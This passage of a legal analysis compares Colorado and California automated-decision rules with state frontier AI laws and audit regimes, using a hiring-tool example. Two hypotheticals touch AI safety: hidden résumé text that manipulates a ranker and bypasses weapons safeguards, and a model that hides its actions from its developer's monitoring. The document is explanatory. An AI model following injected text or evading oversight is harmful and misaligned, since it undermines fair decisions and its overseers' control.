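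Losing the exclusion mainly makes a provider less certain whether it has duties under the rules. The chatbot still has to materially influence a consequential decision before it is covered, and subsection (3) still limits the documentation duty to products marketed, sold or licensed for such decisions. But the provider can no longer stop its analysis at the definition of ADMT, and has to examine its advertising, its contracts and perhaps what its sales staff knew.

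A provider could keep the exclusion by banning consequential decisions on its consumer chatbot and allowing them, with human review, in its business products. The statute requires the policy to contain the prohibition but sets no standard for enforcing it. A provider that ran advertisements aimed at landlords would fail the first condition even if its policy contained the ban.

### Training a general model in California

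California can require a risk assessment before anyone uses a model, because one trigger is using personal information to train ADMT for significant decisions. Under CalPrivacy's final text, the business must intend to use the information this way, and "intends to use" includes permitting others to do so, planning to permit it, and advertising that use.

Training a general-purpose model does not trigger the duty by itself. CalPrivacy's November 2024 proposal would have covered training AI that was *capable* of being used for a significant decision, and it separately listed generative models such as large language models. Nearly every general chatbot would have qualified. The final version replaced the capability test with one based on intent and dropped the reference to generative models.

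The definition of intention is still broad. It is unclear whether the "use" that a business permits or advertises means using personal information for training or using the finished ADMT to make decisions. Because companies advertise finished products rather than training data, a cautious provider would assume that permitting customers to make hiring decisions with its model can count as intention.

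In California, a policy that requires human review helps the provider, because software is not ADMT if its use meets the state's test for human involvement. A provider that permits hiring decisions only with that kind of involvement has not permitted anyone to use its model as ADMT. The same sentence in an acceptable use policy can therefore keep a provider outside California's training trigger but make it lose Colorado's exclusion for language tools. However, a policy that says only "human review" might allow a recruiter to approve rankings without analyzing them, which would not meet California's test.

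Whether the rules apply also depends on where the training data came from. California's privacy statute does not treat information as personal if a business reasonably believes that the individual, or widely distributed media, lawfully made it public. Much of the web text used to train a general-purpose model may therefore fall outside the rules, though private conversations with a chatbot would not.

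A California business that makes ADMT available to another business for a significant decision must also give that business all the available facts it needs for its own risk assessment. The duty applies only to ADMT trained on personal information. The regulations do not list the facts required, but a customer is most likely to need those about the tool's logic, limitations and output, because its assessment must cover them. The supplier does not have to run new tests. Colorado's duty is easier to check because a deployer can compare what it received with five items listed in a statute.

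### One hiring tool and three companies

Suppose a frontier developer sells a software vendor API access to a general-purpose model, and the vendor uses it to build a tool that ranks job applicants. The developer's terms permit hiring uses with human review, but the developer doesn't advertise those uses and doesn't know what the vendor is building. The vendor sells the tool to an employer that receives 200 applications from Colorado and California. The employer chooses which skills count most, and its recruiter opens only the 20 highest-ranked files.

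**The frontier developer** probably has no duties under either state's automated-decision rules. Its model is a component of the ranking tool, but the developer did not design or market the model for that purpose and had no actual knowledge of the tool. The vendor also changed what the model was for. In California, the developer hasn't advertised the model for hiring decisions and permits that use only with human review, so it has a good argument that training the model did not require a risk assessment.

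**The vendor** is a developer in Colorado, because it sells covered ADMT for hiring. It must give the employer all five items of documentation, but the act requires training-data categories only "to the extent known", since the vendor may know little about how the frontier developer trained the model. When the vendor switches to a new version of the model that ranks applicants differently, it must tell the employer if it knows or should know that the change is likely to matter. It would be sensible for the vendor to fix the model version in its contract and test each replacement.

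In California, the vendor's duties depend on its size and what it does with data. If it is large enough to count as a business under the state's privacy law, it must do a risk assessment before fine-tuning the model on 50,000 old applications so that the tool can reject people unaided. It must also give the employer the facts the employer needs for its own assessment. A five-person vendor is usually too small to count as a business, but if it handles applicants' data on the employer's behalf, it is a service provider under the same law and must cooperate with the employer's assessment.

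**The employer** has the duties to applicants. It owes Colorado applicants that state's notices, correction and human review. For the Californians among the 180 people whose files stayed closed, it probably needs a risk assessment and a pre-use notice, and it must answer requests for access. A Colorado applicant who asks for details can learn the names of the tool and its developer, but the developer named may well be the vendor. The act doesn't clearly entitle the applicant to know whose model the tool uses.

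### The proposed duty to obtain upstream documents

The Colorado Department of Law tried to close some of this gap in its August draft with a rule for "midstream developers". These are companies that build covered ADMT into their own covered ADMT product and supply that product to another developer or a deployer. If the recipient further configures the product before using it, as the employer does when it chooses the skills, the midstream developer would have to reasonably obtain all the documentation the upstream developer created under the act and make it available downstream.

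The term "midstream developer" is new, but such a vendor already meets the statute's definition of a developer. Byte Back (2026), a legal blog, instead describes it as a type of entity that the statute does not cover. The draft would add a duty to collect another company's documents.

The rule might achieve little in this example. It refers to documents created by the developer of covered ADMT, and the frontier developer probably does not count as one and has created no such documents. The vendor could ask, receive nothing and still comply. The draft's illustration seems to go further. In it, a company that builds third-party language models into an application must obtain the documentation "to the extent possible" for *any* ADMT used as a component, and the word "covered" is left out. Even so, the rule would only require the vendor to collect documents, without requiring the model's maker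 to write them.

The draft also cites the wrong section for developers' documentation. It refers to documentation created under section 6-1-1704, which contains the deployer's notices to individuals, instead of section 6-1-1702. This looks like a drafting error, and a court would probably read it as one. A vendor should check whether the rules adopted on November 19 kept the midstream duty, and in what words, before building a procedure around it. Either way, the vendor can ask for the same information by contract, and it has the most bargaining power before it signs.

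It is unclear who counts as the deployer if the vendor runs the tool itself and sends the employer only a shortlist. According to Byte Back, the department asked for comments on how to define an "ADMT vendor" and how to divide responsibility when a vendor operates the technology on a deployer's behalf. An employer that outsources the ranking may still have to provide the notices, because it still decides whom to hire.

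### If the developer markets the model for hiring

In a variation of this example, the frontier developer publishes a page inviting employers and software vendors to use its model to choose job applicants, and everything else about the ranking tool stays the same.

In Colorado, the developer has now marketed its component for use in covered ADMT. It can't rely on the vendor's modification, because the vendor is using the model for the advertised purpose. If it knows that this vendor has built a ranking tool, perhaps because the vendor appears on the page as a partner, it also can't claim that it lacked actual knowledge. If it doesn't know, it could still argue that it falls within the exclusion, since the text refers to knowledge that the component was integrated into covered ADMT, not to a general hope of selling to recruiters. That result would be odd, because it would favor developers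 that advertise widely and don't keep track of who uses their models.

If the developer knows, it counts as a developer under the act, and subsection (3) no longer protects it. It must describe the model's intended and inappropriate uses, training-data categories and limitations, and provide instructions for human review. For example, if it has found that the model ranks people with career breaks lower for no good reason, the documents should list that as a known limitation.

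The statute is less clear about who must receive the documents. It requires a developer to make documentation available to each deployer of covered ADMT "developed by the developer", but the vendor, not the frontier developer, developed the ranking tool. The Colorado Department of Law's *Statement of Basis, Specific Statutory Authority, and Purpose* (2026) likewise summarizes the duty as providing documentation to deployers, and doesn't mention other developers. The midstream rule would help here, because upstream documents would now exist and the vendor would have to pass them to the employer. The frontier developer could also avoid the question by publishing the documents on its website, where any vendor or employer could read them.

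In California, a developer that advertises its model for hiring counts as intending that use if the advertised use replaces human judgment. Advertising that the model can "reject unqualified applicants automatically" meets this condition, but advertising that it helps recruiters prepare for interviews probably doesn't. A developer that intends its model to replace human judgment in hiring must complete a risk assessment before training it on personal information.

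The requirement might still not apply if the developer decides to sell to recruiters only after training has finished. The duty attaches to the processing of personal information for training, so the developer would have no training left to assess until it fine-tuned the model or trained its successor. Its duty to supply facts does not depend on when it made the plan, but that duty is owed to a business that receives ADMT to make a significant decision. The employer makes that decision, not the vendor, so the duty is clear only when the frontier developer sells directly to the employer. When it sells through the vendor, the employer may have to rely on whatever the vendor managed to find out.

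## Which documents and audits can serve both sets of rules?

A frontier developer that sells a résumé ranker could use one system card for both its transparency report and the documentation it gives customers under Colorado's law. The frontier laws let a developer publish the report inside a system card, and Colorado prescribes no format for the documentation. Apart from the product description, little of the paperwork can serve both sets of rules. No state accepts a frontier framework in place of California's risk assessment, or a risk assessment in place of a framework. The annual audit that Illinois will require from 2028 checks how a company handles catastrophic risk, so it won't show whether a hiring tool is fair.

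### Four documents compared

| | California risk assessment | Colorado developer documentation | Frontier framework | Transparency report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Weigh the benefits of a use against its risks to privacy | Help a deployer use the tool properly and write its own notices | Set out how the company assesses and limits catastrophic risk | Describe a model when the developer releases it |
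| Unit assessed | A use of personal information, or a set of similar uses | A decision tool, or a component of one | The company's procedures for its frontier models | A model, or a substantially modified version of it |
| Risks covered | Privacy harms in a broad sense, including discrimination and lower pay | The tool's known risks, limitations and inappropriate uses | Catastrophic risk | Catastrophic risk, for large frontier developers only |
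| Author | The business that uses the information | The company that makes or sells the tool | A large frontier developer | Any frontier developer |
| Audience | The business itself, and the state on demand | Deployers | The public | The public |
| Update trigger | A change that adds to harm or weakens a safeguard; review every three years | An update likely to affect relevant performance, or a change in intended use, limitations or risk mitigation | A material change to the framework; review every year | Release of a new or substantially modified model |

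The biggest obstacle to using the same documents for both sets of rules is that the rules assess different things. Suppose a large frontier developer sells one model as three products, for hiring, promotions and tenant screening. Under the frontier laws, it needs one framework and one transparency report. In Colorado, it needs three sets of documentation because the products have different uses and limitations. In California, each employer or landlord that is large enough to be covered and lets the tool replace human judgment must assess its own use. If 200 customers meet those conditions, they must complete 200 assessments in total, in addition to any assessment the developer must complete for training the model on personal information.

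### What one document can supply to another

The description of intended uses is the easiest item to share, because the transparency report and Colorado's documentation both require it. The developer should make it specific enough for deployers. "Assists with business tasks" might be enough for a transparency report, but a deployer would learn almost nothing from it. "Ranks applicants for warehouse jobs by comparing their résumés with the job description" works for both, and an employer can draw on it when describing its own purpose in a California risk assessment.

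Restrictions on use carry over almost as well. The transparency report already has to include any restriction that applies to all customers, and the same text helps the developer explain, as Colorado requires, when a business should not use the tool. A restriction in only one customer's contract isn't generally applicable, so the developer can leave it out of the public report, though that customer may need it in the Colorado documentation.

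A description of a tool's known limitations can be reused in several documents. Suppose a developer finds that its ranker scores two-page résumés above one-page résumés with the same content. The frontier laws don't require the developer to publish this, since it has nothing to do with catastrophic risk. But if the developer includes it in the system card, the same passage can serve as part of Colorado's documentation, and an employer can use it in California, where the CPPA (2026) regulations require the risk assessment to identify the assumptions and limitations of the tool's logic. The most valuable reuse here is between the two automated-decision documents, and the system card is only a convenient place to publish the information.

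A company can also keep one version log for both sets of rules. Colorado requires developers to keep records, including version identifiers and changelogs, for at least three years. California requires a business to keep the original and every updated version of a risk assessment. In Illinois, a developer that redacts its transparency report must keep the unredacted text for five years. A log that links each model version to the documents about it would meet all these requirements, provided the company keeps each record for the longest period that applies to it.

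A company can reuse its governance roles only in part. A frontier framework describes who makes sure the company follows it, and a California risk assessment names the people who supplied information and approved it. One chart of responsibilities could support both, but the California assessment must be approved by someone with a say in whether the processing it covers goes ahead. If a frontier developer's head of model safety has no say in whether the personnel department uses software to rank applicants, that person's approval isn't enough.

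Some security evidence can also serve both sets of rules. California's privacy regulations require some businesses to have annual cybersecurity audits. *CCPA Regulations on Automated Decisionmaking Technology, Risk Assessments, and Cybersecurity Audits* (Francis and Gluck, 2025) says businesses need not complete these until April 1, 2028 at the earliest. A frontier framework must cover the protection of unreleased model weights. If the same access controls protect the weights and the applicants' files, the company can collect evidence about those controls once. The privacy audit is about personal information, though, so evidence that the weights are secure does little to satisfy it if the résumés are on an unprotected server.

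The employer has to do its own weighing, because that depends on its applicants and plans. The developer's test results may not hold for those applicants. A ranker that treats men and women alike on the developer's 50,000 test résumés could still do badly at a company where half the applicants earned their qualifications abroad.

The employer's work also doesn't help the developer's safety staff, because a study of how a tool affects warehouse applicants contains no evidence about whether the model inside it could help someone make a pathogen.

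### Rules on reusing an assessment

Of the provisions covered here, only California's expressly lets a business reuse a whole assessment. Under the CPPA text, a business may use a risk assessment "prepared for another purpose" if it contains everything California requires, or if the business adds whatever is missing. In the regulations' example, a company that plans to sell personal information has already written an assessment under another state's law. That law did not explicitly require some of the operational details, the decision on whether to go ahead, or the name and position of the person with authority over the processing, so the company has to add them.

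Lawyers differ in how encouraging they are about reusing existing assessments. Ogletree Deakins suggests folding California's questions into an existing privacy or AI ethics review. *New CCPA Risk Assessment and Automated Decision-making Technology Regulations*, an article on the legal publishing site JD Supra, answers "Probably not" to the question of whether businesses can just rely on assessments they made for other states. These positions are compatible, since a business can start from an older assessment but will probably need to add to it.

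Read literally, a frontier developer's study of catastrophic risk is also a risk assessment prepared for another purpose, so the provision doesn't exclude it. But the study would contain so little of the required content that the developer would in effect have to write a new assessment. The main exception is training, because a developer that has to assess its use of personal information to train a decision tool might reuse descriptions of its data sources and security from its safety program's documents.

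California also accepts one assessment for a set of similar activities that present similar risks. An employer that uses the same ranking tool in the same way at 12 warehouses can probably cover them all in one assessment. If the employer adds software that analyzes applicants' facial expressions in interviews at two of the warehouses, the risks are no longer similar and those interviews need a separate assessment.

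Colorado's act has equivalence provisions for creditors, schools and insurers, but none lets a developer replace its documentation with a frontier document. A system card can still qualify on its content if it is reasonably understandable to a deployer and contains the five required items, but a framework about biological weapons would not. Colorado also has no impact assessment that a business could reuse in California, because the state repealed that requirement before it took effect.

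Under Connecticut's SB 5, according to Morrison Foerster's summary, the seller of a hiring tool can either give employers the information they need for their notices or agree by contract to take over the employers' obligations. A vendor with 300 customers could therefore write most of the notice once and reuse it for all of them. The notice must state the tool's trade name and purpose, the kinds and sources of personal data, and how the tool will assess that data. A vendor that has prepared good documentation for Colorado should already have most of this information.

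Some frontier AI laws let developers follow federal rules in place of the state's own. Illinois's emergency management agency must designate any federal rules that are at least substantially equivalent to the state's on incident reporting, catastrophic risk and independent audits, and developers can then choose to follow those instead. Wilson Sonsini says that the corresponding provisions in California and New York cover only incident reporting. A developer that chooses the federal standard in Illinois and fails to meet it violates the Illinois act. None of these provisions mentions risk assessments or documentation for decision tools.

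### What counts as a change

Even when two documents share a paragraph, different events can make each of them out of date.

| Event | California risk assessment | Colorado developer notice | Frontier framework | Transparency report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A new model version ranks applicants differently | Update if this adds to a harm or weakens a safeguard | Required if the developer should know the change is likely to matter | No change | Required if the model is new or substantially modified |
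| An employer starts using its hiring tool to choose whom to demote | Assess the new use | Not required unless the developer changes the intended use, limitations or risk mitigation | No change | Not required |
| Many applicants complain that the tool invades their privacy | May require an update | Required if the developer revises the stated limitations | No change | Not required |
| The developer raises its threshold for a dangerous capability | No change | Not required | Publish the change and a justification within 30 days | Not required |

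In California, an update that makes a tool fairer and creates no new harm doesn't require a new risk assessment. Colorado requires developers to announce any update that is likely to affect outputs or performance in a way relevant to the intended use, so they must announce a large improvement as well as a decline. Colorado's definition also expressly includes changes to default settings. A vendor that changes a default so that its ranker favors recent experience probably has to notify its customers, even though the model's weights haven't changed and the frontier laws require nothing.

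Conversely, a developer might retrain a frontier model extensively enough to require a new transparency report, while the résumé ranker built on it gives practically the same results. The ranker's vendor would then have a new model version to record but perhaps no material update to announce. It would have to test the ranker again to know whether it has one.

California's regulations set two deadlines that could apply when a business puts an existing tool to a new use. They list a change of purpose as an example of a material change, which gives the business up to 45 days to update its assessment. But they also require an assessment before a business begins using ADMT for a significant decision. An employer that moves its tool from hiring to demotions could argue that it has only changed the purpose of existing processing and so has 45 days. It would be safer to treat demotions as a new activity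 and finish the assessment first.

The deadlines can also leave an employer with little time. Suppose a frontier developer releases a new model and its transparency report on March 1, and a vendor switches its ranker to that model the same day. The new version ranks older applicants lower. Colorado gives the vendor a "reasonable time" to announce the update, and the vendor takes five weeks. In California, the employer's 45 days run from the material change, even if it learns of the change later, so it has only ten days left. An employer can avoid this with a contract that requires the vendor to give notice before each update.

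### Illinois's annual audit

From January 1, 2028, a large frontier developer must hire an independent third party every year to audit its compliance with the framework section of Illinois's act. A company that first becomes a large frontier developer after that date, or shortly before it, has 90 days from when it qualifies. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, the auditor must have demonstrated competence in frontier model safety, neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result.

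The developer must give the auditor all material reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it has published, though it can impose security and confidentiality rules. The auditor reports on whether the developer has substantially complied, where it has materially deviated, and how it could improve. The report must also assess the developer's internal controls. According to DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), these include its "designation and empowerment of senior personnel" responsible for carrying out the framework.

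An auditor with access to unpublished records can check specific promises that outsiders can't. A vague promise is still hard to check, and the auditor will probably have to ask the staff being audited what it meant.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. The developer makes the redactions itself. It may remove what is necessary to protect trade secrets, security and public safety, and must explain the redactions as far as those concerns permit. DLA Piper points out that the act gives no state body an explicit right to the unredacted report, although the developer must keep it while the model is deployed and for five years afterwards. A report of serious deviations could still help the attorney general bring a case, because a developer that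 breaks its own framework faces penalties.

The published report will be of limited use to an employer choosing a hiring tool. It won't show how the model ranks applicants, though it may show that the developer keeps its safety promises, which is some evidence of good management. The developer could pay the same auditor to test its ranker separately, but a large second contract might raise doubts about the auditor's independence, and the result would not be part of the audit Illinois requires.

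### California's two audit laws

California took another approach on September 9, 2026, when Governor Newsom signed two bills that regulate auditors without requiring any AI company to be audited. These laws come closer than any other to treating both groups together, because they apply to audits of any "AI system or model". They can cover both a test of a tenant-screening tool and a review of a frontier framework.

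AB 1405 creates a public register. According to the text reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), anyone who offers, sells or conducts a "covered AI audit" from January 1, 2029 must first register with the state's Government Operations Agency. A covered AI audit assesses the controls, processes or systems for an AI system or model that are necessary to comply with state law. The definition doesn't require the audit to be compulsory, so it probably covers an employer voluntarily paying a firm to check whether its ranker meets the no-discrimination condition of CalPrivacy's hiring exception.

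Some audits seem to fall outside the act. Like Illinois's employment law, it applies only to AI, so it may not cover an audit of a lender's fixed points formula. It probably doesn't cover an audit performed only for Illinois's act either, since auditors register by listing the California laws they audit under. But the same framework usually has to satisfy SB 53, and an auditor who also vouches for its compliance with that law would need to register.

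It is unclear whether in-house audit teams can audit without registering. The act's definition of an AI auditor excludes them, because it covers only those who assess a system on behalf of a third party, but the ban on unregistered audits applies to any "person". The ban is most sensibly read as covering only outside auditors, because otherwise a company's own staff would need a registration that the act doesn't seem to offer them.

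Registered auditors must follow widely recognized industry standards where suitable ones exist. They can't audit their own work, so a consultant who largely wrote an employer's risk assessment can't later audit it. They also can't assign anyone who had material responsibility for the subject of the audit while working for the client in the previous 12 months. Licensed accountants count as meeting the independence rules if they follow their profession's standards.

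The audit report must describe the audit's limitations, including anything within its scope that the auditor did not assess and any important gaps in access or evidence. This is useful because readers could otherwise mistake an incomplete audit for a thorough one. The report goes to the client, but the act doesn't require the client to publish it. An auditor who breaks the rules can lose its registration, and the agency can refer the case to the attorney general.

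SB 813 adds a higher status for auditors, that of an "independent verification organization" with demonstrated expertise in assessing the risks of AI. The Government Operations Agency must set out how auditors can qualify by January 1, 2028. The enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) requires the agency to consider candidates' technical staff, conflicts of interest and independence. A verification organization may charge clients market rates, but no payment can depend on its findings.

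The act has a modest legal effect. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit performed to a standard identified under the act is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. A landlord sued over a screening tool could present such an audit and still lose. The agency has not yet identified any standards, and it isn't clear that they will address discrimination as well as catastrophic risk. An earlier version, described in an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, would have gone further, with a separate commission on AI standards and safety and audits against both an "advanced safety standard" and state law.

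SB 813 also requires the agency to accept, where practicable, reports and audits that were prepared for substantially similar requirements. This provision covers only the section on designating verification organizations, so it doesn't let an employer submit a verified safety audit to CalPrivacy instead of a risk assessment.

California's SB 1119 requires operators of companion chatbots to undergo independent child safety audits. Tobey and colleagues describe it as the only law in the country that does so. California has no similar requirement for hiring tools or frontier models.

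### Connecticut and Virginia

WilmerHale's description of California as the third state to enact an AI audit law of this kind, after Connecticut and Virginia, may lead companies to overestimate what the other two states have in place. According to DLA Piper, Virginia's SB 384 only directs state officials to evaluate the feasibility and impact of a system of verification organizations. It therefore gives auditors no official status yet, sets no standard for them to apply, and gives an audit no legal effect.

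Connecticut's position is less clear. Morrison Foerster's account of SB 5 mentions advisory groups and a planned program in which companies could test AI products under reduced regulation, but no verification organizations and no duty to be audited. Under the act, a court hearing an employment discrimination complaint may consider evidence of anti-bias testing or similar efforts. Employers can do this testing themselves, so the provision encourages good testing without creating a class of approved auditors.

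A company can't at present rely on a certificate from either state to satisfy the automated-decision rules or the frontier laws.

### New York City's experience with hiring audits

The best evidence on compulsory AI audits comes from New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023. Employers may use a covered automated hiring or promotion tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. They must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates.

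In the audit, the auditor mainly compares the rates at which the tool selects people of different sexes, races and ethnicities. If the tool advances 30 percent of women and 40 percent of men, the impact ratio for women is 30 divided by 40, or 0.75. The law requires the employer to publish the ratio but sets no minimum, so a tool can complete the process with a ratio of 0.4 or 0.95. Federal and state discrimination law may still apply to the tool.

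The city's rules also cover only tools that largely control the decision. A tool is covered if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or lets it override other conclusions, including human ones. An employer that gives the score the same weight as other factors can therefore decide that it doesn't need an audit.

Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 student investigators check what applicants could find from 391 employers. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates, so fewer than 5 percent of the employers had posted an audit. This figure is not a compliance rate, because many of the employers may have used no covered tool. The researchers chose the term "null compliance" because an outsider can't tell whether an employer that has posted nothing is breaking the law, has no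 such tool, or has decided that its tool falls outside the definition.

*Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf, Kennedy and colleagues, 2024) draws on interviews with 16 experts and practitioners involved in these audits. It concludes that the law had not established an effective auditing regime. The law didn't make clear which tools it covered or who counted as an independent auditor, so auditors, vendors and employers worked out the answers among themselves. Auditors also had trouble getting the data they needed. Sixteen interviews can't show how common each problem was, but they help explain why so few audits reached the public.

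The New York State Comptroller then audited the city's enforcement and published the results in *Enforcement of Local Law 144* in December 2025. The city's consumer and worker protection department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of noncompliance. The comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. They also made test calls to the city's 311 hotline about hiring tools, and three quarters of the calls didn't reach the right department. The department had received only two complaints about such tools. The 17 cases weren't proven violations, but differences of judgment alone can't easily explain the gap between the two reviews. The gap suggests that the small number of complaints was poor evidence that employers were complying.

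None of this shows that the published audits were wrong. The more serious weakness was that each employer first decided whether the law covered its tool. An employer that expects a bad ratio has reason to decide that the law doesn't apply, because publishing the ratio could help a rejected applicant sue, while the city's fine for a first violation is at most $500.

Illinois's audit should suffer less from this problem than New York City's, which let employers judge whether they were covered. Whether a company needs an audit in Illinois depends on computing power and revenue, which are harder to dispute than the weight a recruiter gave to a score. Only a few companies are involved, so a missing report would be conspicuous. But large frontier developers write the framework that the auditor checks, so they set most of the test themselves, whereas New York City prescribed the calculation that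 employers' audits had to use.

An audit of a decision tool under California's new laws could be weak because the business would choose whether to have one and could limit what the auditor examined. AB 1405's requirement to disclose gaps would help the business understand what it had bought, but applicants would benefit only if the business published the report or had to produce it in a lawsuit.

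California's cybersecurity rules offer a stronger model. The CPPA text requires the auditor to certify that the review was independent and "did not rely primarily on assertions or attestations by the business's management". The report must also identify the evidence examined and explain why it justifies the findings. A similar rule for hiring tools would require the auditor to examine the rankings and the recruiters' records before accepting an employer's statement that a person made every decision.

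## Where do the two sets of duties pull against each other?

A company can comply with both sets of rules at once, unless it is a large frontier developer that has made a careless promise in its framework that conflicts with the other rules. The two sets still pull against each other in milder ways. A truthful statement in a transparency report can be used as evidence against the developer in Colorado, and an urgent safety fix can change who gets a job interview.

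### The test for a conflict

Two laws conflict if one requires what the other forbids. California does not ban developers from disclosing a model's weaknesses, but if it did, a developer selling hiring software in Denver would have to break either that ban or Colorado's duty to describe known limitations. Two laws are in tension, but not in conflict, if a company can obey both but doing so costs money or gives an opponent something to use in court.

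Much of the apparent conflict disappears because the frontier laws allow companies to keep some information secret but do not require them to, so companies can still disclose it when the automated decision-making rules require it.

### Trade secrets and security

The three frontier acts have almost the same redaction clause. Under the SB 53 text that AGORA reproduces, a developer may redact the documents it publishes where necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe the character of each redaction and justify it, as far as those concerns allow.

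The clause covers only what a developer publishes, so a developer can redact a test result from its public system card and still send it to a Denver employer under a confidentiality agreement.

The Colorado General Assembly wrote separate limits for developers and deployers:

| Document | Reader | What the company may hold back | Must it say so? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier framework or transparency report | The public | Trade secrets; details that would endanger its cybersecurity, public safety or national security; whatever another law requires it to redact | Yes, with a justification, as far as those concerns allow |
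| Colorado developer documentation | Deployers | Trade secrets; information that state or federal law protects | Yes, if the deployer needs the information for its own notices |
| Colorado notices and explanations | The individual | The same, plus details that would compromise security and anti-fraud programs required by law | Yes for trade secrets and protected information; the clause on security programs has no such duty |

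California's pre-use notice can also omit trade secrets and security-sensitive details, and the summary in National Law Review mentions no duty to tell people about the omission. An employer that uses one form in both California and Colorado should include the statement Colorado requires.

The two sets of laws don't allow exactly the same grounds for withholding information. A developer may redact a frontier document to protect public safety, but it may not withhold documentation from a Colorado deployer on that ground. Suppose a developer learns that a string of text hidden in a résumé makes its model rank that applicant first, and that the same string bypasses the model's safeguards against helping with weapons. The developer has good reason to keep the string out of its public report. Colorado requires it to tell deployers about the limitation but not to disclose the string, so it can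 obey both laws by warning that hidden text may manipulate the ranking and advising employers to remove it.

A frontier developer can also keep its model weights secret in Colorado, because the act's definition of human review expressly doesn't require disclosure of weights or source code.

The Computer & Communications Industry Association's *Automated Decision-Making Technology Rulemaking* (2026), comments to Colorado's attorney general, argues that deployers must choose between revealing sensitive details and risking enforcement. For example, the exemption for security and anti-fraud programs covers only those "required by law". An employer that voluntarily screens for faked résumés can't clearly rely on the exemption, and might have to show that its method is a trade secret. This uncertainty comes from Colorado's act and would exist even if no state had passed a frontier law.

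Colorado's duty to disclose that information was withheld also has a gap. If the tool's developer withheld information from the deployer, the act doesn't clearly require the deployer to tell the applicant, who may then receive an explanation that looks complete but isn't.

Trade-secret law generally protects information only if its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. A developer that redacts its training-data sources as a trade secret, then describes them to 300 customers without confidentiality terms, will struggle to defend the redaction.

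### Published statements as evidence

In Colorado, the intended uses listed in a transparency report help determine whether the company is a developer of a decision tool and whether it can be liable for discrimination. Neither set of laws prevents the attorney general or a rejected applicant from quoting the report.

A "documented" use counts toward making a component's maker a developer and toward its liability for discrimination. But the word is missing from subsection (3), which limits the documentation duties to tools marketed or sold for consequential decisions. If a transparency report lists "ranking job applicants" as an intended use and no advertisement or contract mentions it, the developer has documented the use but can argue that it never marketed the tool for it. That argument would be harder to make if the developer published the report on launch day beside a link to the price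 list.

A chatbot with the same line in a list headed "intended uses" would probably lose Colorado's exclusion for language tools, because the list is very direct evidence of intention.

Under the frontier laws, a developer that intends its model for hiring must say so in its report, and a large developer that leaves this out faces penalties for publishing a noncompliant report. Disclosing the use, however, brings duties under Colorado's law. The two sets of duties are in tension, but a developer can comply with both by stating the use truthfully and accepting the Colorado duties that follow.

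Published restrictions on use can help a developer limit its liability. In a discrimination case under Colorado law, a developer is liable only to the extent that the deployer used the tool in a way the developer intended, documented, marketed, advertised, configured or contracted for. A published ban on hiring uses is good evidence that a recruiter used the tool in some other way, unless the developer's contract with the recruiter allowed it.

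The same evidence can determine whether a contract term is valid. Colorado voids terms in contracts between developers and deployers that shift one party's liability for its own discriminatory use of ADMT to the other. The ban doesn't apply to a developer that met its documentation duties if it never intended or promoted the use. CCIA objects that these limits conflict with standard arrangements between sophisticated companies.

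A published limitation can help either side in a lawsuit. If a system card discloses that the model ranks people with career breaks lower for no good reason, an applicant who sues can use the passage to show that the developer knew. But Colorado requires courts to divide fault between developers and deployers, so the developer can use the same passage to show that it gave a warning. The warning will probably carry more weight if it appears in the documentation the employer received than if it appears deep in a long system card.

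CCIA asked the attorney general to rule that publishing general examples of use, including some in areas such as hiring or lending, doesn't by itself bring a company under the act or prove actual knowledge. It proposed relying instead on facts such as contract terms that authorize the use and setup templates for it. The request about knowledge is reasonable, because a list of examples isn't evidence that a particular customer has built a ranking tool. The request about coverage is harder to reconcile with the statute, because documented and advertised uses count under it.

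### Keeping records and deleting them

The retention rules set minimum periods, so they don't conflict with each other. According to National Law Review, California's retention period for risk assessments is long because an assessment may matter in later enforcement or litigation.

California's privacy statute, by contrast, lets people ask a business to delete personal information it collected from them, and limits what the business may collect and keep to what is reasonably necessary for its purposes.

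California's deletion right doesn't truly conflict with Colorado's record-keeping duty, because the right has an exception for information a business needs to comply with a legal obligation. Suppose a Californian applies for a job in Denver, is rejected and asks the employer to delete everything. Colorado's act seems to cover this applicant, since it extends to anyone whose opportunity in Colorado a business evaluates, though CCIA complains that the reach of those words is unclear. The employer must keep its Colorado compliance records for at least three years. California's exception, on its face, isn't limited to obligations under California law.

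The exception covers only what the employer needs. That probably includes the ranking, the tool's version number, the notices and the reasons for the decision, but not a 40-minute video interview that nobody used in the decision, unless another rule requires the employer to keep it. The employer's main burden is sorting its records before the first deletion request arrives.

Frontier records rarely raise this problem, because an unredacted framework or an Illinois audit report is mostly about a company's models and procedures. Users' conversations are the likely exception. No frontier act specifically requires a developer to store them, but a developer might promise in its framework to keep suspicious conversations for two years for investigating incidents. If a user then asks for deletion, the developer could argue that the promise is a legal obligation, because SB 53 requires it to follow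 its framework. The privacy statute's separate exception for security would be a safer basis for refusing, because the SB 53 argument would let a company override people's deletion rights by adding a promise to its own framework.

### Urgent changes to a model

A frontier developer may need to replace a model overnight. For example, it might discover on Monday that a model has been hiding its actions from the company's monitoring, and move every customer to a safer one on Tuesday. A résumé ranker that had used the first model would then put different people in the top 20.

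Colorado's act lets the ranker's vendor change models first and tell employers afterward, so it doesn't delay the switch. But the act doesn't exempt safety updates from the notice. It exempts bug fixes only if they don't materially influence the tool's intended use or its relevant outputs and performance.

The frontier laws are stricter about timing, because a developer must have a transparency report for a new or substantially modified model by the time it deploys the model. SB 53 makes no exception to this deadline for emergencies. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments in the report, even if it has had only a day to carry them out. The developer could avoid the problem by returning to an older model that already has a report.

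The employer may be the last to learn that the underlying model has changed. Under Colorado's act, the frontier developer doesn't have to notify the vendor if it never marketed the model for decisions like hiring, and the vendor may take weeks to notice that the rankings have changed. An applicant who asks which version of the tool ranked them could therefore get the wrong answer. The employer wouldn't necessarily be at fault, because it only has to supply the version details it received from the tool's developer.

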